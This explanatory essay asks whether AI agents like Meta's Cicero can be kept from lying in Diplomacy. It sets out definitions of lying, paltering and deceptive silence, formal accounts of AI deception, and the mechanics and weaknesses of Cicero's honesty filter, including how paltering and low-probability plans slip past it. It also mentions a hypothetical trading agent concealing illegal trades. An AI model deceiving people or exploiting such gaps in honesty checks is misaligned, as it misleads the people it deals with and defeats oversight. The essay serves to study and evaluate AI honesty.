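# Can AI systems be kept from lying in strategic games, and does it help to see their plans?

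## Diplomacy and what counts as a lie in it

Diplomacy is a strategy board game in which seven players, each commanding a European great power before the First World War, compete for control of the map. Allan Calhamer devised it in 1954 and began selling it in 1959. The game has no dice or other element of chance, and play depends heavily on negotiation. Before each round of moves, the players negotiate in private and make promises that the rules don't require them to keep. They then reveal their moves all at once.

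AI researchers have used Diplomacy as a test for several decades, because a program that plays it well has to cooperate with people who may be about to betray it. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) presented Cicero, an agent from Meta and the first to reach human-level performance in the full game, including negotiation. Diplomacy players routinely lie to each other, but Cicero's designers tied its messages to the moves it was planning at the time. What counts as a lie in such a game is harder to define than it seems, and the definition affects whether a similar rule could keep other AI systems honest in strategic games and who would have to see their plans for it to work.

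### The rules that matter here

The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Players try to hold as many supply centres as they can, and the number they hold sets how many armies and fleets they may keep. Each turn, players give every unit one order, which can be to hold its place, move to an adjacent region, or support another unit that is holding or moving nearby. A fleet can instead carry an army across water. All units are equally strong. When two forces contest a region, the one with more support takes it. If their support is equal, there is a standoff and neither moves.

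Players negotiate because a unit can support another player's unit. A player acting alone can rarely overpower a neighbour who defends, so progress usually requires a partner. Before the spring and autumn moves, players talk privately in pairs about anything they like, including planned orders, truces, promises for later turns and rumours about third parties. Then they all submit their orders simultaneously. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agreements are not binding, so a player has to consider that others may be dishonest or "may simply change their plans".

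A player who holds 18 of the 34 centres wins outright and takes the whole score. Most games end before anyone reaches 18, by agreement or at a fixed date, and a scoring system then divides the points. Cicero's games stopped at the end of the game-year 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring, which gives each player a share proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold. Suppose four players finish with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres. The squares are 144, 100, 64 and 16, so the player with 10 centres gets 100/324, or about 31%. If that player takes one centre from the leader on the last turn, the two tie at 11 and each gets 121/322, or nearly 38%. The successful betrayal gains the player almost seven percentage points, and nobody can retaliate after the last turn.

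### Why talk that binds nobody can still inform

Economists call messages of this kind cheap talk. Sending them doesn't itself change anyone's payoff, they bind nobody, and no outside party can verify them. A sensible listener should ignore them in some games but not in others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, so no announcement beforehand changes anything. But talking first can help a good deal when two people want to spend the evening together and disagree only about whether to go to football or the opera. A speaker who announces "opera" and then goes there gains if the listener believes it.

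In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed the cases in between. In their model, a sender knows the state of the world, a number t that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver doesn't know t and chooses an action a after hearing the sender's message. The receiver wants a to equal t, while the sender wants it to equal t + b, where b measures their conflict of interest. Each loses the square of the distance between a and the action he wants. The sender can reveal t exactly when b = 0, but full disclosure fails for any b above zero, because the sender would overstate t if the receiver believed every report.

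Vague communication is still possible. For b = 1/20, the most informative equilibrium has three messages, "low" (t below 2/15), "middle" (up to 7/15) and "high", and the receiver responds with the midpoint of the range: 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15. The sender has no reason to misreport. At the border t = 2/15, for instance, the sender's preferred action is 11/60, halfway between 1/15 and 3/10, so "low" and "middle" are equally good. Below the border the sender prefers "low", and above it "middle". The number of usable messages falls as b grows, and once b reaches 1/4 the sender can't convey any information. For every b there is also an equilibrium in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

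In Diplomacy, b, the gap between two players' interests, differs from neighbour to neighbour and from turn to turn. When France and England both want Germany out of Holland, France gives up nothing by offering support, and keeping the promise would benefit both, so England has reason to believe it. When they are discussing which of them will end up with Belgium, England can learn almost nothing from the same words. Bakhtin and colleagues contrast Diplomacy with chess, Go and poker, which are purely adversarial and in which communication has no value. Their agent handles incoming messages much as the theory recommends. It weighs what a message suggests against whether the other player would benefit from doing something else, without judging whether the message is deceptive. Diplomacy differs from the textbook case in that orders become public at the end of every turn, so a listener can compare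 them with what the speaker promised.

### Two ways to build a player

A modular agent keeps planning and language in separate components. One component reads the board and the conversation so far and produces a plan, which is a list of orders such as "army Picardy to Belgium, army Burgundy supports". Another uses that list and the conversation to write the message. Because the list is ordinary data, a developer can read it, store it beside the message, or write a rule that limits the agent to messages that match its current plan. Such a rule is an honesty constraint. Cicero has one, and its planned moves are called its "intent".

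An end-to-end language model uses one network for everything. It receives the rules, the board and the conversation as text, and it writes its messages and orders as text. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how such a model generates text. The text so far, split into pieces called tokens, determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token. A selection rule then picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one drawn from the distribution the scores imply. The chosen token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats. This process has no designated place for a plan. The network's internal activity may well contain something that functions as one, but a developer has to search for it.

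### One position, five kinds of conduct

England has an army in Belgium and a fleet in the adjacent North Sea. France has armies in Picardy and Burgundy, which both border Belgium, and plans to attack from Picardy with support from Burgundy. Two units against one will take the province, but if England orders its fleet to support the army in Belgium, the sides are equal and the attack fails. England would rather send the fleet to Norway, an unoccupied supply centre, and will do so if Belgium seems safe. Whether the attack succeeds therefore depends on what England believes just before orders are due.

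If France denies everything and says, "I have no designs on Belgium this turn," it is lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) restates the traditional definition, under which to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. This definition needs two adjustments for games with AI players. Because it requires the addressee to be a person, it would make lying to a program impossible, so here the addressee can be any player. It also covers only statements, and much of Diplomacy consists of promises. A promise conveys that the speaker means to carry it out, so a promise the speaker does not intend to keep when making it is also a lie.

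France has still lied if England sees through its denial. A statement can also be a lie even if it turns out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade turns out to be there. Similarly, France might deny the attack while planning it, then call it off because a message from Germany makes Burgundy look exposed. The denial now matches France's orders, so anyone who compares only messages with orders will miss the lie.

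If France says nothing about Belgium, it has not lied on the traditional definition, which requires a statement, so "lie of omission" is strictly a misnomer. Deception is a wider notion, but philosophers disagree about how wide. According to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), some hold that deception must be intentional, others accept cases in which the deceiver does not believe the thing to be false, and some give omissions a critical role. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, in passages quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberately withholding information as deception if it leads someone to a false conclusion. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) likewise counts a language model's deliberate attempt to conceal facts in order to maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. France's silence therefore misleads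 by omission if England already thinks Belgium is safe and the silence sustains that belief, but it is only discretion if England has no view or thinks Belgium is unsafe.

Third, France might talk only of Norway, saying "It's empty, and Russia can't get there before you." Both claims are true, but France chose the topic to draw the fleet away. Philosophers call this paltering. In the standard example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him last night. Like silence, paltering misleads without a false statement, but the speaker actively causes the false belief.

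In the fourth case, France promises to leave Belgium alone and means it, so the promise is not a lie. Ten messages later the position looks different, and France decides to attack. If France then writes to England that the truce is off, it has changed its plan honestly. England can bring its fleet back to defend, and has lost only the expectation that France would keep its promise. The attack still breaks that promise, but England has had fair warning.

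The fifth case is the same except that France does not tell England it has changed its mind. No sentence France sent was false at the time. But after the change, England is relying on a belief that it got from France, that France knows is out of date, and that France could correct with one line.

| What France does | Lie? | Misleading by omission? | Broken promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Denies the planned attack | Yes | Not needed | Yes, if the denial doubled as a promise |
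| (b) Says nothing | No | Yes, if England already thinks Belgium safe | Only if an earlier promise stands |
| (c) Talks only of Norway | No | Yes | No |
| (d) Promises peace sincerely, changes its plan and tells England | No | No | Yes, with warning |
| (e) Does the same and does not tell England | No | Yes, from the change onwards | Yes, without warning |

Bluffs have no row of their own in the table. A bluff suggests a strength or an intention that the player does not have. When France tells England "touch Belgium and I'll throw everything at London", it is lying if it has no such plan. If France sails a fleet into the Channel only to frighten England, it deceives without lying, because it has made no statement. In a double bluff, a player tells the truth and expects to be disbelieved. For example, if France has a reputation for treachery, it might mislead England by announcing an attack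 on Belgium that it does plan to make.

Mistakes must be distinguished from all of these. A player who misreads the map and tells England something false has neither lied nor deceived. This distinction matters in practice for language models because they make many mistakes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds jokes, fiction and role-play as other ways to say something false without lying.

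### Three requirements, and what it takes to check them

On this evidence, an honest player must meet three separate requirements. Its message must match its plan when it sends it, which rules out the denial. It must not mislead by selection or silence, which rules out the talk of Norway and some of the silences. It must also either keep to the plan it has conveyed or announce the change, which rules out the quiet reversal but permits the open one. An agent can meet any one of these requirements and fail the others, and an enforcer needs different information to check each.

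To check that a message matches the plan, the enforcer needs the plan as it stood when the message was sent and a way to tell which orders a sentence in English commits the speaker to. The developer of a modular agent has a record of the plan, but England never sees France's plan, even afterwards. After the attack, England cannot tell from France's final orders whether France lied from the start or made a sincere promise and dropped it a minute before the deadline, so it cannot distinguish case (a) from case (e).

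Checking whether France misled England through selection or silence requires knowing not just France's plan but also what England believed, what effect France expected its words to have, and what France could have said instead. The answer also depends on how much candour a player owes. A strict rule would require France to announce every attack to its victim, and nobody can play Diplomacy that way. Bakhtin and colleagues warned that even an agent that honestly discusses its intended moves may reveal to a rival which territories it is about to attack. A milder rule would forbid silence only where France's own earlier words support England's false belief, and a choice of topic only where France makes it in order to mislead. Players could follow this rule, but checking the part about topics requires knowing France's reasons, which a list of planned orders doesn't contain.

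Follow-through is the easiest to check from outside. England has France's promise in its inbox, can see that no retraction followed, and reads the orders with everyone else. It doesn't need access to France's planning, but the promise must be definite enough to break, such as "I'll stay out of Belgium this turn" rather than "we're friends". However, England can only check after Belgium has fallen. To prevent the silent reversal, an enforcer has to see the plan change and make France send a message before orders are due, which again requires the developer's access to France's planning.

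### A formal definition, and what "intends" can mean for a program

Talk of reasons and beliefs sounds out of place for software. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues tried to make it exact in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), with definitions that refer only to how agents behave. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate them briefly. The setting is a structural causal game, a diagram with variables for chance events, decisions and payoffs and with arrows for what influences what. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

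1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T has a false belief about φ.
3. S does not believe φ.

Here, an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. S intentionally causes an outcome if S would have been content with another action had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. Player S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and player T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gains 2 for escaping attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 by defending, whereas an honest retreat would bring an attack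 and leave it with 1. T therefore acts as though S were strong, while S knows that it is weak. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would rather retreat and get 3, which shows that it defends in order to prevent an attack. The example meets all the conditions even though neither player says anything.

In the Belgium example, φ is "France will leave Belgium alone" and England is deciding where to send its fleet. Suppose the province is worth 1 to France. If France denies that it will attack, the fleet goes to Norway and France gets 1. If France tells the truth, the fleet stays home and France gets 0. But if the fleet were going to leave whatever France said, the truth would also yield 1 and France would have no reason to prefer the denial. France therefore denied the attack in order to move the fleet. The same reasoning applies to staying silent and to talking about Norway, when each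 is compared with telling England the truth. A sincere promise does not meet the definition, because France believes φ when making it, but a silent reversal does.

The definition sorts the five cases much as the three requirements do, with two differences. It does not distinguish lying from misleading by omission, and it covers only deception that works. If England would have sent its fleet to Norway regardless, England has no belief about Belgium in the required sense and France has deceived nobody, though the denial was still a lie. Applying the theory to Diplomacy also stretches it somewhat, because the games of Sahbane and colleagues have a single time step, whereas a promise and the orders that follow it are at least two decisions.

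The same paper tests two ways to enforce such a definition, and both have drawbacks. The first trains S as if its action could not influence T at all. This produced an honest player in the war game. In a second game, where S could earn something only by informing T about a hidden number, S learned nothing, because the method removes helpful influence as well as harmful influence. The second method, shielding, tests each candidate policy for deception during training and keeps only those that pass. It found the best honest policy in both games. But the test has to check every possible state of the game and requires both players' policies. That is feasible in a toy game, but Sahbane and colleagues concede that it might be intractable in anything larger.

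The notion of intention carries most of the weight here, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop it further. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Had the money been certain to arrive anyway, he would not have lit the fire, so he intended to collect it. Had the car been doomed anyway, he would have lit the fire just the same, so he did not intend its destruction. In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcomes Y if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

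E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

where U is the agent's payoff, and if no smaller set of outcomes would do. The paper is careful to separate this from intentions for the future, and the two are easy to confuse in Diplomacy. "France intends to attack Belgium" describes a plan. "France mentioned Norway intending to draw off the fleet" gives the reason for a message. Cicero's "intent" is of the former kind only. It is what an enforcer needs to check that messages match plans, and it leaves open whether a true message had a misleading purpose.

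Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural test of intent for systems whose payoffs and beliefs nobody can inspect. The tester fixes the outcome, runs the system again, and sees whether its behaviour changes. When GPT-4 was told to get a user to say "banana", it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user said "banana" unprompted but continued when the user said "apple", so by this test it intended "banana" and not "apple". The equivalent for France would be to tell the agent that England's fleet has already left for Norway and see whether the denial disappears. A developer can run this test, but an opponent can't rerun the agent in the middle of a game.

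The test may also give wrong results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added a remark about already knowing how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user bomb-making. A more plausible explanation is that the added sentence named the explosive and so changed how the model interpreted the request, or that it shifted the balance between helping and avoiding harm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the general problem. A change of context easily alters a language model's beliefs, but the model may also read a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so an experimenter who edits the prompt cannot be sure whether the model has changed its beliefs or is playing a role.

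Asking the model afterwards what it intended does not settle the matter. Shkolnikov considers a guessing game in which a model must secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and answer only "DONE". If the game is run repeatedly with random selection switched off, the model's state is identical each time up to the question "which number did you choose?". If randomness is then switched on for the answer, the model can give different numbers. Since nothing differed between the runs before the answer, no particular number can have been fixed beforehand. Treating the later answer as evidence of an earlier choice is an error he calls deferred commitment. Similarly, a language model that plays France and explains after the turn that it had always meant to take Belgium may be making up the plan as it explains it.

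He proposes a more useful comparison for a stock-trading agent that might conceal an illegal trade, between how often it denies trades it made and how often it confesses to trades it didn't make. A false denial protects the gains, while a false confession brings no advantage. A model that is merely unreliable should make both errors, and one that makes mainly the profitable error is sensitive to what it gains from the falsehood. The equivalent in Diplomacy would be to compare false denials of attack with false announcements of attack. An asymmetry there still wouldn't show whether the strategy came from the prompt, from human games in the training data, or from somewhere else.

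The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception without reference to intention, as any signals that lead a receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. This is sensible for an inventory of risks, since England loses Belgium whether or not France meant to deceive it. But the definition is too coarse as a rule for players, because it makes a lie hard to distinguish from a sincere peace promise that France later abandons. Both give England a false belief from which France profits. An honesty constraint needs that distinction, because an agent that isn't allowed to revise its plans after speaking can hardly play at all.

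### If everyone has agreed to it, is it still a lie?

An older objection to the whole enterprise is that people who play Diplomacy know others will lie to them, and most play for that reason. Hugo Grotius held in the seventeenth century that a lie violates the hearer's right to judge freely, and that a person who has consented to hear untruths has given up that right. He wrote that "No Wrong is done to him that is willing". On his definition, France has not lied. Thomas Carson reaches a similar result without appealing to rights. He holds that a liar must warrant the truth of the statement, meaning promise or guarantee it at least implicitly. If two hardened negotiators routinely misstate their lowest price, and each knows that the other knows it, they warrant nothing and so do not lie.

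This overstates what Diplomacy players have agreed to. Carson's negotiators discount each other's figures entirely. Diplomacy players can't treat each other's messages that way, because a joint attack works only if one player believes the other's offer of support and orders units accordingly. If everybody had really consented to treat all messages as unwarranted, the players might as well stay silent. They have agreed to a game in which players lie and the rules don't punish them for it, and a lie in that game works only because some messages are true. Carson complains that a rival definition makes it impossible for a notoriously dishonest person to lie to people who distrust him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carson's own definition seems to have the same consequence.

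The objection is stronger as a moral point, since a player who loses Belgium to a false promise has probably not been wronged, or not enough to complain about. But it has limits in Cicero's case. The website that hosted the games tells users that it takes part in AI research, but Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing a machine in those games. Players who consent to lies from fellow hobbyists may not be consenting to lies from an undisclosed program.

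Diplomacy is useful for studying honesty even if lying in it is not wrong, because players often have something real to gain from lying, and the gain can be measured in supply centres. A rule that keeps an agent truthful when it has nothing to gain from lying has barely been tested. Because the game permits lying, though, its results are limited in what they imply elsewhere. If an agent under no constraint lies to another player, that is weak evidence about how it would treat a customer or a supervisor, who never agreed to play. Developers' honesty rules often exempt role-play for this reason. But if an agent lies when it is supposed to be under an honesty constraint, the constraint has failed, even if the other player agreed to a game that allows lying.

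## How Cicero ties its messages to its planned moves

Cicero's honesty constraint comes mostly from the order in which the program works. It chooses its moves first, writes messages based on them, and discards drafts that seem to contradict them. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), describes four steps: Cicero predicts what everyone will do, refines the prediction into an intent for itself and its partner, writes several candidate messages, and filters them. The strength of the constraint depends on the details, which Bakhtin and colleagues give in their paper, many of them in a long supplement.

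### Choosing the moves

Cicero first estimates how likely each of the other six players is to give each plausible set of orders. These estimates start from an imitation model, which Meta's team trained on human games to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation so far. Cicero uses this model and a second one that doesn't use the conversation to shortlist 35 sets of orders for each player.

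Imitation alone would make the agent easy to fool. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, the imitation model gave a probability of about 94% to England convoying an army to Norway, the natural move. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave the convoy to Belgium a probability of 85%. The model probably treated the thanks as a sign of a real agreement, because people in the training games seldom write such a message without one.

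Cicero's planner, piKL, corrects for this by assuming that each player wants to do well but also plays roughly as a person would. It gives a way of playing, π, the score

U = u(π) − λ · D(π, τ).

Here u(π) is the share of the points the player can expect, given what the others do. τ is the human-like play that the imitation model predicts, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from it. λ sets how heavily a departure counts. The planner takes the probability that a person would choose a move, multiplies it by exp(Q/λ), where Q is the move's expected value, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

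In an invented example, people in England's position attack 20% of the time and otherwise hold, and attacking would gain England half a percentage point of the total score. If λ is 0.3, the predicted chance of an attack stays at about 20%. If λ is 0.001, it rises to 97%. Cicero can't know how calculating its opponents are, so it mixes six values of λ that span this range. It repeats the calculation 256 times for each opponent, each time adapting its forecast of one player to its forecast of the other. Over these repetitions, moves that only a gullible player would make, like the convoy to Belgium, lose most of their probability.

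The expected values come from another model, which learned by playing against copies of itself without exchanging any messages. Meta's team penalized this model for straying too far from human play, because earlier agents trained purely by self-play had developed habits that human allies didn't share, and so did badly in games with several people.

Cicero forecasts each opponent's moves separately, using only its own conversation with that opponent. If France and Germany are plotting against England, the forecast of England's moves has to leave the plot out, because England can't react to a plot it hasn't heard about. Cicero then combines the six forecasts and gives more weight to combinations in which the other players' moves fit together, since those players may have made private deals with each other.

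Finally, Cicero picks the orders that do best against the combined forecast, with a slight preference for orders that fit what it has said. It always settles on a single set of orders, although in game theory the best strategy is often to choose at random when players move simultaneously. If Cicero planned to attack Belgium with a probability of 60%, it would be unclear whether "I'll stay out of Belgium" was honest. Bakhtin and colleagues say they had the planner output one action to avoid inconsistency between what Cicero says and what it does.

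Cicero also changes its plan in response to what other players say. In another example, Cicero plays France, is at war with England, and has just proposed a truce. If England agrees and asks Cicero to withdraw its fleet, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that England will pull back too, withdraws the fleet, and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and sends the fleet against Edinburgh. If England agrees but also asks Cicero to leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because leaving both would expose it too much.

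### Turning the moves into a message

An intent lists orders for two players, Cicero and the player it is addressing. Cicero's half is the plan it has just chosen. For the recipient's half, Cicero picks the plausible orders that would help it most. Orders count as plausible if they are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely ones, both in the planner's forecast and in a model of what people propose in such conversations. This makes the recipient's half closer to a request than to a forecast. If Cicero is playing France and asks England for support, the intent shows England giving it, even if England is more likely to do something else.

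The intent also extends into the next turn, but the planner chooses orders only for the current one. An imitation model fills in the later orders with what people would typically have in mind, because Bakhtin and colleagues considered careful planning less important when future positions are so uncertain. If Cicero tells England "I'll help you against Germany next year", the promise may match the intent but not anything the planner has worked out.

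The intent also leaves out third parties' moves, so when Cicero tells England that Italy is about to attack, the intent contains no Italian orders for that claim to match. The team considered richer intents that would include these moves or set the tone of a message, but such intents were harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

The dialogue model writes each message in English based on the intent, the board, recent orders and the whole conversation. It is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small for 2022, which Meta's team trained first on text from the internet and then on messages from 40,408 games played on webDiplomacy.net. The same position can lead to different messages depending on the intent. In one example, Cicero plays England and can carry an army across the sea. If the intent is to land the army in Belgium with French help, Cicero asks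 France to support the landing, but if the intent is to land in Norway and help France into Belgium, Cicero offers France support.

A separate model determines whether Cicero writes to a player, based on the board and the conversation but not the intent. The team added a few fixed rules to make Cicero more talkative. For example, it tries to greet every player at the start of each turn in the first two years, and it writes to any player with whom its first plan of the turn involves cooperation. None of these rules requires Cicero to contact a player it is about to attack.

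Each time Cicero sends or receives a message, it computes a new intent, and when the turn ends it plays the last one. In the league games it couldn't always do this, because players had only five minutes to negotiate and Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message. The team therefore gave each of the six conversations its own computer and used another to keep the orders up to date. The computer handling the conversation with England, for example, restarted its work only when England wrote, and it could reuse a stored intent for several messages in a row. A message to England could then rest on a plan that didn't yet reflect what Germany had just said. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that messages could be "slightly stale" in this way.

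### Learning what a message commits its sender to

To learn to write from intents, the dialogue model needed millions of human messages, each paired with the plan it expressed. The website's records contain players' messages and the moves they ordered, but not what they were planning when they wrote.

The simplest solution, pairing each message with the orders its sender gave at the end of the turn, would teach the model to lie. If a human France wrote "I'll leave Belgium alone" and then attacked it, the model would learn that a player who is planning to attack Belgium promises to leave it alone. Cicero would then reproduce the lie whenever its planner selected that attack. The final orders also don't show what France intended when it wrote the message if the promise was sincere and a later message changed France's mind.

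The team's answer was to label each message with the moves it conveys, whatever the sender went on to do. They trained another model, the intent model, to predict players' orders from their conversation, and they wanted it to learn mainly from turns in which people's orders matched their words. To find those turns, they calculated a "lie score" for every turn in the data:

L is the largest value, over all pairs of players i and j, of Σ P(i writes m to j at the start of the next turn).

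The sum runs over a list of accusing messages m, such as "you lied to me last turn". An early version of the dialogue model, trained without intents, supplied the probabilities, so nobody had to label lies by hand. If France promised to stay out of Belgium and then took it, an accusation from England becomes more likely and the score goes up. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the intent model on the rest.

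The score measures lying only roughly. It rises when somebody is likely to complain, so it also flags sincere promises that a player later broke, and it can miss lies that the victim would never notice. Confusing lies with broken promises does little harm when training the intent model, because the orders contradict the words in both cases. The team chose the 5% as a cut-off, not as an estimate of how often people lie in Diplomacy, and many lies may have stayed in the remaining 95%.

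The intent model then labelled each message, reading the conversation only up to that point so that later changes of mind couldn't affect the label. The team also inserted an invented message from each player to the other, "I've entered those orders", to make the model predict as if the two had just reached an agreement. This let the model label messages that mean little on their own. In one example, England offers to support France's army in Belgium, France replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England answers "Alright i'll support you in". The label specifies an order for England's fleet to support the move from Belgium to Holland.

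To test the labels, the researchers took 194 messages, wrote down the orders that each one expressed, and counted how often the model's prediction contained them. A basic version of the intent model succeeded 77% of the time. This rose to 87% when the researchers started from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations, to 93% when they added the invented agreements, and to 97% when they used the lie score to remove the 5% of turns that were suspect. The lie score added only four points, or about eight messages in this small sample.

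### What the dialogue model read

Several accounts of Cicero describe this step wrongly. Peter Park and colleagues (2023), in an earlier survey also titled *AI Deception*, write that Cicero's creators trained it "on a 'truthful' subset of the dataset". Some online commentators say more specifically that the dialogue model learned only from truthful people. The phrase about a truthful subset comes from Bakhtin and colleagues, who use it for the intent model. According to their supplement, they trained the dialogue model on all 12,901,662 messages except for 20,563 that they set aside for validation. The 5% cut appears only in the supplement's explanation of how they made the labels.

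Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, told Vice that the language model "needed to overcome the density of human lying in the training data", which is consistent with the supplement.

The labels made that possible. When the human France in the example promises to leave Belgium alone and then attacks, the intent model should label the promise with orders that leave Belgium alone. The dialogue model then trains on a plan to stay out of Belgium followed by a promise to do so, which is what an honest player would write. The lie stays in the data, but the model no longer learns to lie from it. To delete lies, the team would have had to find them, whereas relabelling can work even on lies that nobody has spotted.

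This labeling can also fail because the intent model uses the board as well as the conversation. If Belgium is such a tempting target that the model predicts an attack despite the promise, the message will be labeled with an attack, and the dialogue model will be trained on a lie. People also seldom tell their victims about an attack in advance, so few messages to a victim would carry an honest label of attack. Bakhtin and colleagues report that hostile plans sometimes produced intents unlike any in the dialogue model's training data. The model therefore had the fewest training examples for situations where a player has the most reason to lie.

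### How often the messages matched the plan

Two expert players rated messages from three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations. The first, a plain language model, received only the conversation. The second also received the board state and recent orders, and the third, which Cicero uses, received the intent as well.

| What the model saw | Consistent with the plan | Consistent with the board | Notably high quality |
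|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 76.2% | 61.9% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 83.3% | 84.1% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 92.9% | 87.3% | 37.3% |

Adding the intent cut the number of messages that contradicted the plan from 21 to 9 out of 126. It made much less difference to mistakes about the board, most of which the second version had already eliminated. The developers, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, called control through intents "critical to this research" and pointed to these ratings.

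The improvement is probably real, but there are reasons to be cautious about the figures. Both raters were co-authors of the paper and knew that a model had written every message, though not which model. They had also picked the situations for being interesting, so the error rates may not be typical of a whole game. The plain language model scored 76.2% without seeing the plan, which suggests that the standard isn't very strict. A message such as "Good luck this turn!" is consistent with almost any plan because it doesn't commit the sender to any move.

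### The last check before sending

The ratings apply to messages before filtering. Cicero puts each draft through several filters. One of them, the intent-correspondence filter, checks the draft against the plan. It uses a model that predicts orders from conversation to estimate how likely Cicero's planned orders are, first without the draft and then as if Cicero had sent it. If the draft lowers the probability by more than 0.005, Cicero doesn't send it.

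Suppose France is planning to attack Belgium, and the model gives the orders for that attack a probability of 0.300 before any new message. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Draft to England | Probability after the draft | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have no designs on Belgium this turn." | 0.120 | −0.180 | Blocked |
| "Norway's empty, and Russia can't get there before you." | 0.298 | −0.002 | Passes |
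| "Thanks, that's really kind of you!" | 0.292 | −0.008 | Blocked |
| "I'm going to attack Belgium." | 0.700 | +0.400 | Passes |

The filter blocks the lie and lets the honest announcement through, although another filter, for messages that would hurt Cicero's own prospects, might block the announcement. The first filter also blocks the harmless thank-you. Friendly players are slightly less likely to attack, so a polite message can lower the predicted chance of an attack without making any claim about it. The remark about Norway passes because it hardly changes the model's prediction of France's moves, even if France sent it to draw England's fleet away.

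The check works only if the prediction model treats messages as mostly truthful. If the model had learned that people often deny an attack just before making one, a denial would barely lower the predicted chance of an attack, and the filter wouldn't block it. The filter may also miss lies because of its threshold, which, according to the supplement, seems to apply to the absolute difference between the two probabilities. If so, when the planned orders start with a probability of 0.004, no message can lower it by 0.005, so the filter can't block even a message that flatly contradicts them. Such low starting probabilities are quite possible because a player with many units has a huge number of possible sets of orders.

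Bakhtin and colleagues tested the filter on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. An annotator had found that 20 of the messages contradicted their intents. The filter caught 13 of these (65%), but it also blocked 24% of the other messages, or roughly 240. With only 20 contradictions to test on, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The team also chose the filter's threshold using the same messages, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new ones.

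Even so, on these figures only seven contradictions would get through the filter among some 760 messages, or just under 1%. At that rate, Cicero would have sent about 50 messages in the league games that contradicted its plan, a little more than one per game. This is only a rough estimate, since a later version of Cicero played in the league.

In live play, the filter blocked 18.8% of the dialogue model's messages. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games that Cicero played against itself concluded that most of the blocked messages weren't clear contradictions, though many were badly written or vague. The expert found no case in which a blocked contradiction would have helped Cicero. This suggests that the contradictions were mostly mistakes by the dialogue model, with no sign that Cicero had found a way to lie to its advantage. The review therefore didn't test how well the filter would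 work on an agent that was trying to lie.

The other filters deal mostly with nonsense. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell real human messages from corrupted ones, together rejected 53% of drafts in the league games. The team also banned roughly 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because the dialogue model tended to invent details about its personal life, past games and problems with the website. Players chat about these things, but Cicero had no information about them, and its planned moves could not show whether such a claim was true.

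### Forty games against people

Cicero played in an online league under these constraints between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It played 40 games against 82 different people and sent 5,277 messages. An equal share of the points among seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The player ahead of it averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held within the league.

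Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that they reached human-level performance by controlling Cicero's messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They also admit that it sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans. They don't count the honest and dishonest messages in the 40 games, so their evidence for "largely honest" is Cicero's design and the tests before the league. Other researchers later tried to count these messages from the transcripts.

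Elsewhere, the developers were fairly precise about what they meant by honesty. The essay *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, a member of the team, as saying that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", but that it sometimes changes its plans. Goff, answering questions through MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, because the team could see that its messages matched its plans when it sent them and that the plans changed afterwards. The team could check this by reading Cicero's intents, which the people playing against it could not see.

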